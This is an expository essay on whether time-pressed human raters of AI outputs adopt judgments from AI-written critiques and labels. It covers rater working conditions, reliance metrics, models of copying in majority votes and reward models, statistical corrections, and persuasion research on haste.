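# Whether Hurried Human Overseers Adopt the Judgments of AI-Written Critiques and Labels

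## Where AI drafts enter human oversight, and how little time overseers have

People judge the outputs of AI systems at nearly every stage of development. They compare a chatbot's answers, mark passages as false or hateful, and try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Developers use these judgments to train the model, test it, or decide whether to release it. Raters, annotators and red-teamers are all overseers in this sense. Before giving a final answer, an overseer may see another AI's judgment of the same output. This AI draft can be a label, a critique, an argument or a confidence score.

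In 2023, contractors who rated Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relayed reporting by Bloomberg. They received a user's question, the AI's response, and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google cautioned in its instructions that such answers may often misrepresent the evidence. Suppose the rater also sees a critique in which a second AI claims that the response gives the wrong year for a treaty. The rater could open a source and check the year, which might use up most of the three minutes and leave the rest of the response unread, or could record the error without checking and go on to the next task. If the critique is right, both choices lead to the same rating, so the rating alone doesn't show whether the rater checked.

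### How human judgments train and test models

The best-known use of such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a large number of these choices, and it gives each answer a numerical score. The predicted probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are their scores, so a two-point lead means a probability of about 88 percent. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly, and no person looks at most of those answers. A mistake that raters make consistently can therefore affect far more answers than the ones they read.

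*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe one of OpenAI's rating operations. Contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT responses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

Other overseers label text or try to make a model fail. Workers at the contractor Sama flagged disturbing passages so that OpenAI could train a content filter. Red-teamers write provocative prompts to draw out biased, false or toxic output before users see it. Fact-checkers compare a model's sentences with outside sources, and developers use the results to measure how often the model is wrong.

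OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) makes the case for giving human raters AI help. People struggle to find every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model that learns from their ratings may produce work that looks good but contains errors they systematically miss. OpenAI therefore trained models to write critiques of summaries, and showed raters eight critiques with each summary. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge outputs that are too hard or too numerous to judge alone. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher described the worry as the point where models' ability to generate outputs overtakes people's ability to supervise them.

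### The forms an AI draft takes

Some AI drafts contain a full verdict and others only part of one. A pre-annotation is a machine-generated label for a person to accept or correct. A confidence score adds an estimate of how likely the label is to be correct. A critique points out flaws and may leave the rating to the overseer, while an argument makes the case for one answer. Red-teamers may get a suggested attack, which is a prompt that another model proposes as likely to make the target misbehave. This suggestion also contains a judgment, because it directs the red-teamer to one supposed weakness and away from others.

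A single assistant can produce several of these at once. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Google DeepMind for raters who check the accuracy of AI-written sentences. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons about what they show, and rates the claims and the sentence. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common rating as the label. The confidence score is the share of the remaining outputs that agree with that label. If 40 outputs remain and 30 rate the sentence accurate, the label is "Accurate" and the confidence is 0.75. A designer can show the rater all or only some of this material.

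AI drafts also enter oversight when contractors use AI in ways developers did not intend. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. Under one internal document, people who review other contractors' work may not use AI, even for translation or grammar, and must look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. One contractor told Cox about using AI for "a little boost". It is unclear how common this is, because the evidence comes from a few anonymous workers and dismissals count only the people whom reviewers caught. A developer that pays for unaided human judgment may therefore receive an AI's judgment, submitted as a person's own, in some unknown share of cases.

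### Time limits, pay and quotas

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives the fullest account of raters' time limits. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. Sixty-nine percent of respondents were given an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of these workers felt that the estimate was often too short for accurate work, and a third reported skipping or escalating tasks every week because of it.

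In the interviews, one contractor who checks facts for Google projects all day reported having five minutes per task. A worker at Telus, another vendor, said they had five minutes to review a YouTube video that could run for three hours, and were paid for five minutes even if the review took ten. At $14 an hour, the wage another Telus rater reported, taking ten minutes would reduce the worker's earnings to $7 an hour. A former worker on the platform Outlier had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. The same worker had two-hour slots for red-teaming, and earned nothing if the model had not broken by the end. Under those terms, a red-teamer shown an AI-suggested attack would have a strong reason to try it before thinking of another.

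AWU-CWA and TechEquity circulated their survey through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may well be overrepresented, and the percentages do not generalize to all raters. The evidence for the timers is stronger, because workers at several vendors describe them and the three-minute limit on Bard tasks comes from separate reporting two years earlier.

Quotas and accuracy targets add to the pressure. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that the Google vendor GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97 percent accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. Workers at Sama said their load was 150 to 250 passages a day, according to a Time investigation cited in Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*, whereas the company said it was around 70 per shift.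 Over an eight-hour day, the workers' figures leave two to three minutes per passage and the company's figure almost seven. Raters may also lack expertise in the material. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip material outside their knowledge and asked them to rate the parts they understood.

It is hard to say how much time overseers need. OpenAI estimated that a person needs about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and described this as an easy task. In the DeepMind experiment, raters without AI help evaluated 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every two minutes and 23 seconds, including any online research. This is an average rather than a deadline, but it suggests that quick work is normal even among raters in a research study. AI drafts do not necessarily reduce the time pressure, because a rater given eight critiques has eight more texts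 to read and verify.

Pay varies widely. The Sama workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while the median in the union survey was $15. Fraizer puts the starting wage at GlobalLogic at $16 for generalist raters and $20 or more for "super raters", most of whom hold advanced degrees. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports $28 to $32 for the first super raters, who were full-time staff, and $18 to $22 for those who came later through contractors. A journalist who rates chatbot conversations for Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks, told Nieman Lab that most projects paid $17 to $20. Reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily earn more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), though one of them called the work "very rote" and complained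 of changing, contradictory instructions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 or more for specialists such as lawyers and programmers.

The basis of payment may affect workers' use of AI drafts more than the rate does. The Pulitzer Center found that the platform Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, and SOMO, a Dutch research organization, describes crowdwork platforms that pay workers only if the client approves the result. Under either arrangement, checking slowly costs workers money, and they risk going unpaid if they depart from the answer the client expects. Using a plausible AI draft can save them time and perhaps also help them avoid rejection.

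Reviewers outside the AI laboratories face a similar imbalance. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe offices where a colleague can generate a 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to correct. Some of these experts admit they leave things uncorrected. Unlike overseers in AI laboratories, they don't train or test models, and the evidence comes from a panel discussion, so it supports the general picture but includes no measurements of raters.

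Much about this work is not public, and nondisclosure agreements bind many raters. Only estimates of the workforce's size are available. A union organizer told Fraizer that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, and an internal document that Cox obtained mentions more than ten thousand on OpenAI projects. The laboratories have published experiments with AI-assisted rating, but not how many of their production ratings people make with an AI draft on the screen, how long those people have, or how often the final answer differs from the draft. The reports of five-minute timers mostly concern raters who may have had no AI draft, and the published experiments with drafts did not impose those timers. It is reasonable to infer that ordinary rating work combines AI drafts with such timers, but this has not been confirmed.

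### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI-assisted oversight often treat three questions as one: whether overseers adopt the judgment in an AI draft, whether time pressure makes them do so more often, and whether they come to believe it. We can answer one without learning much about the others. For example, raters might copy labels out of boredom even when they have plenty of time, or copy them in a hurry while privately thinking they are wrong.

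An overseer adopts a draft's judgment when they record it but would have judged differently without the draft. For example, a rater adopts an AI label of "Accurate" if they mark a sentence as accurate but would have marked it inaccurate when working alone. If the rater would have chosen "Accurate" anyway, they agreed with the label but did not adopt it.

Absorption means coming to believe the draft's view and still holding it once the draft is gone. For example, a rater who marked a claim as accurate when an AI draft labeled it that way marks it as accurate again a month later, with no label shown, because they now believe it. A developer can stop adoption by removing the draft, but overseers carry absorbed views into later work.

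Automation bias and anchoring may both lead a person toward the draft's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little search for contrary evidence. For example, a rater who sees two errors listed in a critique may assume the list is complete and not look for a third. Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on the judgment that follows. For example, a rater who would have given a response 3 points out of 7 sees an AI score of 6, reads the response carefully, and settles on 5. More time might well help the first rater look for other errors, but it is less clear that it would help the second, who had already read the response carefully.

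A developer can get the AI's answers without employing anyone, so the human raters are there to catch what the AI gets wrong. Even when the AI's drafts are good, a rise in average accuracy can hide a failure to do this. On the 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind experiment, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and the average unaided human rating 75.1 percent. A typical rater who copied every label would therefore have gained more than twelve points while catching none of the AI's errors. The speaker in *Scalable Oversight* said that assisted raters do better overall, but do worse than they would have done alone on the items where the assistant is wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance.

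The same experiment gives a rough measure of how much independent judgment improves accuracy. Jain and colleagues picked out the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these, and people who had seen no AI draft were right on 71.3 percent. Using the human ratings for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, or about 30 more sentences correct. There would have been no gain if people had copied the AI's label on all 280.

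## Measuring adoption, and what it does to pooled labels

A rater's labels often match an AI draft's without any adoption. Suppose there are two possible labels, the AI draft is right on 85 percent of items, a rater working alone is right on 75 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 63.75 percent of items (0.85 × 0.75) and both are wrong on 3.75 percent (0.15 × 0.25). Their labels therefore match on 67.5 percent of items even if the rater never sees the draft.

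Many experiments still report plain agreement with the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results for experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, and kept 22 papers. Several of the papers they dropped had measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or changes of answer. Even the 22 they kept do not share one definition of appropriate reliance.

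### Measures that use only the final answer

An obvious improvement is to look separately at the drafts that are wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in the Loop*, with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. They define undercorrection as the share of wrong pre-annotations that an annotator accepts, and overcorrection as the share of correct ones that an annotator rejects. Both numbers are needed to describe an annotator's behavior, since someone who accepts everything has an undercorrection rate of 100 percent and an overcorrection rate of zero, and someone who rejects everything has the reverse.

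Undercorrection still reflects both adoption and the difficulty of the task. Annotators in this experiment caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as confused digits, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the accounting rules. Some annotators who accepted a figure that broke the rules would probably have picked it from the table themselves. Every participant saw a pre-annotation, so the experiment can't show how many.

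Jain and colleagues included a group that saw no AI output. On the low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong, these unaided raters were wrong 38.5 percent of the time. Counting every wrong answer on those sentences as over-reliance would give a rate of 38.5 percent even for raters who never saw the AI's output. Jain and colleagues therefore count as over-reliance only the errors that assisted raters make beyond this unaided baseline, on the same items.

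The baseline has to be recent. Over several waves of the study, the accuracy of unaided raters on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent as the pool gained practice. Anyone who compared late assisted ratings with early unaided ones would have credited the assistant with the raters' own improvement. Because a baseline is an average over a group, it can't show which rater adopted which label. If a bad draft leads one rater to copy it and another to check more carefully than usual, the two effects can cancel out in the average.

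### Measures that use a first answer

To detect adoption in a single judgment, an experimenter needs to know the rater's answer before they saw the draft. The simplest measure that uses this initial answer is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions in which the person switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number in which the two initially disagreed. This excludes cases of initial agreement, which removes the problem with plain agreement, but a high switch fraction may be good or bad depending on who was right.

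*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) divides the disagreements accordingly. If the AI was right and the person was wrong, switching is correct AI reliance and staying is incorrect self-reliance. If the person was right and the AI was wrong, staying is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Two ratios follow:

- relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)
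- relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

A person who tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to switch to the AI's answer, and switches in 60 percent of disagreements, will have a relative AI reliance of 0.6 and a relative self-reliance of 0.4. The two add up to 1 however the coin is weighted. Only a sum above 1 suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow an AI from how well they distinguish the cases in which they should.

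For ratings on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the AI's:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

This measure is (5 − 3) / (6 − 3), or about 0.67, for the rater in the anchoring example, who moved from 3 points to 5 because of an AI score of 6. Zero means that the rater ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change in the final answer changes it a lot. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the raters copied the AI and the other half ignored it. Like the switch fraction, the measure doesn't show whether the advice was any good.

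All first-answer measures may underestimate adoption among raters who see the draft together with the item, as raters in ordinary work often do. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, raters gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that committing to an answer in this way can itself reduce over-reliance.

### A simple model of copying

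The effect of adoption on a set of labels is easier to see in a model with two possible labels. The draft is right with probability a. An overseer copies it with probability s and otherwise judges alone, with accuracy h.

When the draft is right, the overseer can be right by judging correctly alone or by copying, so their accuracy is h + s(1 − h). When the draft is wrong, they are right only if they do not copy and then judge correctly, so their accuracy is (1 − s)h. Averaged over all items, accuracy is

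sa + (1 − s)h = h + s(a − h),

which is higher than h exactly when a is higher than h. If the draft is more accurate than the overseer, any amount of copying raises average accuracy, and more copying raises it further.

If h = 0.75, a = 0.85 and s = 0.6, the overseer is right on 90 percent of the items where the draft is right and on 30 percent of those where it is wrong. Average accuracy rises to 81 percent, from 75 percent for an overseer working alone. But the share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches falls from 75 to 30 percent. By the earlier measures, undercorrection is 70 percent and overcorrection is 10 percent.

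We can use the same model to estimate s from data. If unaided raters are right on 75 percent of the wrong drafts and assisted raters on 30 percent, then 1 − s = 0.30/0.75 and s is 0.6. Correct drafts give a second estimate. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgments, they were right on 86 percent of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got right, compared with 71.3 percent unaided, which gives an s of about 0.5. Some of these raters may have found the evidence convincing and copied nothing, so this result suggests only that the value in the example is plausible.

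### Majority votes

Developers often collect several ratings of each item and keep the most common one. The reasoning goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem from voting theory. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If five unaided raters are independent and each is right 75 percent of the time, their majority is correct on about 90 percent of items.

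When raters copy, their labels are no longer independent, because all five see the same draft. Voting theorists have for decades studied a nearly identical model, in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) traces the model from an early version by Boland, Proschan and Tong, in which the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, to later versions in which their competence can differ.

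In the example, each rater has a 30 percent chance of being right when the draft is wrong, so the chance that at least three of the five are right is 16 percent. When the draft is right, the majority is right 99 percent of the time. The draft is right in 85 percent of cases, so the accuracy of the pooled label is 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.16, or about 87 percent. Seeing the draft makes the panel less accurate even though it makes each rater more accurate.

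| Raters per item | Accuracy without a draft | Accuracy with a draft | AI errors caught with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 81% | 30% |
| 3 | 84% | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 87% | 16% |
| 7 | 93% | 87% | 13% |
| Very many | 100% | 85% | 0% |

The share of AI errors caught equals the accuracy in the second column when raters work without a draft. If they are given a draft, adding raters soon stops helping, and a very large panel reproduces the draft even though every rater must be paid.

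A large panel will outvote a wrong draft if each rater is still right more than half the time, which requires (1 − s)h > 0.5. With h = 0.75, s must be below one third. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, prove a more general result for voters of differing ability and any finite number of options. If voters on average favor the right option over any rival by a margin of Δp, the leader's influence must stay below Δp / (1 + Δp). Here the margin is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which again gives one third.

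### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, overseers copy the AI's draft at the same rate whether it is right or wrong. This is probably too pessimistic in many tasks, because overseers can sometimes see that a draft is bad. If they copy correct drafts 60 percent of the time and wrong ones only 30 percent, a panel of five catches 55 percent of the AI's errors and reaches an overall accuracy of 92 percent, compared with 90 percent unaided. The copying rate on wrong drafts matters most for a panel, and it can't be determined from an experiment that reports only an average rate.

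The assumption that raters' own errors are independent is even more doubtful. In the Jain study, a majority vote over an average of 5.5 unaided ratings raised accuracy only from 75.1 to 80.6 percent. Independent errors would have raised it to about 90 percent, so many raters evidently misjudge some of the same sentences.

To build this into the example, suppose unaided raters are right 85 percent of the time on four fifths of the items and 35 percent of the time on the remaining, harder fifth. Their average is still 75 percent, but a majority of five is now right on only 83 percent of items. If the draft's errors fall equally on easy and hard items and s is again 0.6, the same panel is right on 86 percent of items when it sees the drafts. The drafts therefore raise overall accuracy here, whereas they lowered it in the original example. But the share of the AI's errors that the panel catches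 still falls from 83 to 18 percent.

If all the draft's errors fall on the hard items, five unaided raters would catch only 24 percent of them, and copying reduces that to 2 percent. Real raters seem to lie somewhere in between. On the low-confidence sentences, Jain and colleagues' unaided raters were less accurate where the AI was wrong (61.5 percent) than where it was right (71.3 percent). Whether drafts harm pooled accuracy therefore depends on how independent the raters were in the first place, but blind copying hides the drafter's errors either way.

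The model also gives every rater the same draft. Karge and colleagues treat a single leader as the worst case because several leaders do as much harm only if they are all wrong at the same time. Showing raters drafts from different models could help for the same reason, if those models make different mistakes.

### Agreement, test scores and reward models

Developers who lack correct answers often judge labels by how often raters agree. Copying makes this check unreliable. Suppose the draft is only as accurate as the unaided raters, so that a and h are both 0.75. Copying then leaves each rater's accuracy at 75 percent but raises agreement between two raters from 62.5 percent to 76 percent. Beck and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies that reported high quality from pre-annotation, because many of them measured quality by agreement among annotators who saw the same suggestions.

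For this case of equal accuracy, Karge shows that the correlation between two raters' votes is s², which is 0.36 here. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that the vote share of n raters with correlation γ clusters around its average as tightly as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent raters. By this measure, five raters are equivalent to about two independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

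Test scores become misleading too. In the main example, where errors are unrelated and the drafter is right 85 percent of the time, the drafter will match 97 percent of the majority labels from five raters who saw its drafts. A rival model with the same true accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the drafter's, will match only 76 percent. A developer using this test would see a 21-point gap between two equally accurate models. Schroeder and colleagues found inflated scores of this kind in an experiment with AI-suggested labels.

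The effect on a reward model depends on whether the drafter's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. For example, a drafter might regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. If unaided raters pick the right answer in 75 percent of these comparisons, the reward model fits their choices by scoring it about 1.1 points higher than the wrong one, the logarithm of 0.75/0.25. Their mistakes shrink the gap, but the model still favors the right answer. If raters who see the drafts pick the right answer only 30 percent of the time, the model scores it about 0.85 points lower than the wrong one. The developers would then train the chatbot to give confident wrong answers, and collecting more ratings in the same way would only make the model's estimate of this mistaken preference more precise.

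### Correcting the bias with unaided labels

A developer can measure this bias by having people label a random sample of items with no AI draft. The average difference between assisted and unaided labels on the sample estimates how far the drafts have shifted the results. Statisticians use this kind of difference as a correction in a method called prediction-powered inference. Applied here, the method takes the average of the assisted labels over a large set and adds the average of (unaided label − assisted label) over the small sample.

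Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's sentences are accurate. Assisted raters label 10,000 sentences and mark 88 percent of them accurate. The developer picks another 500 sentences at random and gets both an assisted label and a careful unaided label for each. In this sample, the share is 87 percent by the assisted labels and 80 percent by the unaided ones, so the correction is −7 points and the estimate is 88 − 7 = 81 percent.

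The developer could also have used the 500 unaided labels alone, but combining them with the assisted labels gives a more precise estimate. If the two kinds of label disagree on 11 percent of the sample, the standard error falls from about 1.8 points to 1.5. Matching that precision with unaided labels alone would take about 725 of them.

The correction can use a weight, λ, to reduce the influence of poor labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the cheap labels are biased, and that the right λ makes it at least as precise as the trusted labels alone. But the developer has to estimate λ from the same small sample, which can make the result worse. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed data, the correction helps only if the correlation between cheap and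 trusted labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. The threshold is 0.2 with 27 trusted labels and 0.1 with 102. They also found that using the same labels both to choose λ and to compute the estimate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow, a problem that splitting the sample avoids.

Design-based supervised learning is a related method from the social sciences. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for researchers who label documents with a language model and then run a regression on the labels. It lets the researcher sample some items more heavily than others, such as those with low AI confidence, as long as each item's chance of selection is known and above zero. For each item, the method computes

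corrected value = prediction + (R/π) × (trusted label − prediction),

where π is the item's chance of selection and R is 1 if an expert labeled it and 0 otherwise. The prediction comes from a model that uses the cheap label and other information about the item. Suppose an item has a 5 percent chance of selection, the prediction is 0.9, and an expert labels it 0. Its corrected value is 0.9 − 20 × 0.9, or −17.1. As a label for that item the number is absurd. It stands in for the nineteen or so similar items that no expert checked, and the average over all items comes out right.

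Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets that a language model had labeled, with 100 expert labels for each. On a misinformation task, the model's labels were 77.6 percent accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated directly from them was off by 9 points. The correction removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model's labels were only 56.6 percent accurate, the correction barely improved on the expert labels alone (4.9 points against 5.0). Even with 90 percent accurate labels, uncorrected 95 percent confidence intervals in one simulation contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

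These experiments corrected an AI's labels, whereas the labels here come from people who saw an AI's labels. The same mathematics applies because neither method requires assumptions about the source of the labels it corrects. A separate analysis, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), also found that prediction-powered inference gives valid confidence intervals where an earlier correction method fails.

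The conditions are harder to meet in rating work than they appear in the formulas. The items that get an unaided label must be chosen at random. If raters choose which drafts to double-check, nobody knows the selection probabilities and the guarantee no longer holds. The sample also has to come from the same population as the other items, so a new version of the chatbot requires a new sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, and develops a version for rankings in which earlier results determine which pair of models people compare next.

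Above all, the trusted labels must be accurate. Suppose nine in ten sentences are truly accurate. Single unaided raters who are right 75 percent of the time on any sentence would mark 70 percent of them accurate, and assisted raters with the values from the main example would mark about 75 percent. Correcting the assisted figure with the unaided one would move it further from the true 90 percent. Ordinary unaided ratings are enough to measure how much the drafts have changed people's answers, but correcting the results requires more accurate labels, such as those from several independent experts with time to check. Nobody providing those labels may secretly use AI, as some of the contractors in Cox's reporting did.

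Such a sample costs a modest amount. At the speed of the unaided raters in the first wave of the Jain study, five ratings for each of 500 sentences would take about 99 hours and cost roughly $1,500 at the union survey's median hourly wage of $15. Experts would cost several times more. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for dividing a fixed budget between trusted and cheap labels.

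Both methods correct aggregate estimates, such as a model's error rate, the share of harmful answers, or a regression coefficient, without correcting the individual labels. A developer can use them to find out that assisted raters miss most of the drafter's errors. But a reward model trains on individual comparisons, and the methods don't identify which of those are wrong. For training data, the developer has to prevent the copying, for instance with an evidence-only display.

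## What haste does to the way people weigh an argument

The model in the previous section treats the copying rate as fixed. In real rating work the rate varies, and time pressure may be one reason. Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have tested how conditions such as distraction and lack of interest change people's response to an argument. Their participants were mostly students who judged messages about exams, tuition or imaginary animals, so any conclusion about raters is an extrapolation.

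### The two main accounts

Most of this research is based on dual-process theory, the view that people judge either by effortful analysis or by quick cues, depending on their ability and motivation. Shaw and Nave extended the theory to people who use AI, and the next section covers their experiments.

The best-known version is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message, for example by comparing it with what one knows or looking for objections. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) starts from the premise that the likelihood of such thinking varies by situation. It depends on motivation, such as whether the outcome affects the person, and on ability, which includes knowledge, time and freedom from distraction. When both are high, people take the central route and agree or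 disagree based on the quality of the arguments. When either is low, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Most real cases fall between these extremes.

According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, attitudes that people form by the central route generally last longer, hold up better against counterarguments and predict behavior more reliably. On this view, a hurried rater might adopt a draft's judgment without holding it firmly, though whether overseers do this would need to be tested separately.

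Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. Systematic processing is careful thought about the issue, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) consider it unlikely unless a person is both able and motivated to do it. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right", to an easily noticed cue, which takes much less knowledge and time. In this model, people keep thinking until they feel as confident as they want to be. A deadline can stop a rater before that point, and a confident AI draft can bring the rater to it early, even when plenty of time is left.

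Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the distinction with a written message in which a likable or unlikable communicator gave two or six arguments. Some participants expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. They changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by likability rather than the number of arguments.

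Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the strength of the arguments rather than their number, because a long list of arguments can persuade people by its length alone. Raters who see eight critiques of one summary might likewise assume the summary is bad. Students heard a proposal for a compulsory final examination, which came from either a high school class or a national commission on higher education. Their opinions depended mostly on argument strength if the examination was to begin the next year, and mostly on the source if it was ten years away.

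An experiment in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* showed that people can also use both kinds of processing at once. When the task seemed unimportant, the source's credibility alone determined people's attitudes. When it seemed important and the message was clear, the content could override credibility. When it seemed important but the message was ambiguous, credibility influenced people partly by changing what they thought about the content. Even a rater with no deadline might similarly read a borderline response more harshly because a reputable AI has criticized it.

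### Distraction weakens good arguments too

These experiments varied motivation, but a rater with five minutes for a task may be motivated and still unable to think it through. The experiments on distraction come closer to that situation.

Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) found that when distraction kept people from thinking properly, they agreed more with weak arguments and less with strong ones. Students listened to a recorded message about tuition at their university while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The experimenters varied the distraction by changing how often the X flashed.

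The explanation is that distraction suppresses the thoughts a person would otherwise have had. It makes weak arguments more persuasive because listeners think of fewer objections, and strong arguments less persuasive because listeners think of fewer additional reasons to agree. In a later experiment, distraction no longer changed how much argument strength mattered when people had more time to think about the message, which suggests that lack of time and lack of attention impair people's evaluation of arguments in similar ways.

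Haste should make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones and lead them to rely more on cues such as length, confident wording, the source's reputation and how easily the text reads. It need not make them easier to persuade overall.

### One critique in a strong and a weak version

Suppose a chatbot's response reads: "The Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1920. Under its terms, Germany gave up its overseas colonies." Only the second sentence is correct. The rater knows little about the treaty and, working alone, would mark both as accurate.

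The strong version of an AI critique reads, "The date is wrong. Delegates signed the treaty in June 1919. It took effect in January 1920, which explains the confusion." The weak version reads, "The claim about colonies is wrong. The treaty settled a European war, so it dealt only with territory in Europe." The two are about equally long, fluent and confident.

A rater with time can check either critique. For the strong one, they open a source, find both dates, see how the response confused the two, and mark the date as wrong with good reason. For the weak one, they may ask whether a European war could have affected colonies, remember that there was fighting in Africa, or look up the terms. Any of these would lead them to reject the critique.

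Now suppose the rater has thirty seconds left. They read the opening verdict, notice the assured tone and perhaps recall that this AI is usually right. These cues are the same in both versions, so the weak critique is nearly as likely to persuade them as the strong one. A hasty check may even lead them to reject the strong critique. A rater who opens a page about the treaty, sees "January 1920" and closes it could conclude that the response was right.

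As an invented but plausible example, suppose that raters who think a critique through accept 90 percent of strong critiques and 20 percent of weak ones, while raters who go by cues accept 60 percent of either kind. Suppose also that unhurried raters think through 80 percent of critiques and hurried raters only 20 percent.

| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Strong critiques accepted | 84% | 66% |
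| Weak critiques accepted | 28% | 52% |
| All critiques accepted, if half are strong | 56% | 59% |
| All critiques accepted, if 85% are strong | 76% | 64% |

When half the critiques are strong, haste barely changes the overall acceptance rate, although hurried raters accept nearly twice as many weak ones. When 85 percent are strong, haste lowers overall acceptance. Haste raises overall acceptance only if people accept more critiques when they rely on cues than when they think the arguments through. An experimenter who compares only overall agreement with and without a deadline could therefore find no effect, or the opposite of the expected one, even though the raters had lost most of their ability to tell strong critiques from weak ones. In this example, haste shrinks the gap between the acceptance rates for strong and weak critiques from 56 percentage points to 14.

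Whether haste produces over-reliance or under-reliance also depends heavily on the AI's reputation. If raters who go by cues trust the AI and accept 90 percent of its critiques, haste leaves acceptance of strong critiques at 90 percent and raises acceptance of weak ones from 34 to 76 percent. If they distrust it and accept only 30 percent, haste cuts acceptance of strong critiques from 78 to 42 percent and barely changes acceptance of weak ones.

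### Does understanding begin with believing?

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues made a stronger claim, which implies that haste makes people more likely to believe any statement they read, whatever its source. They attributed to Descartes the view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether it is true. Spinoza held that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people should leave them believing false statements but should not make them doubt true ones.

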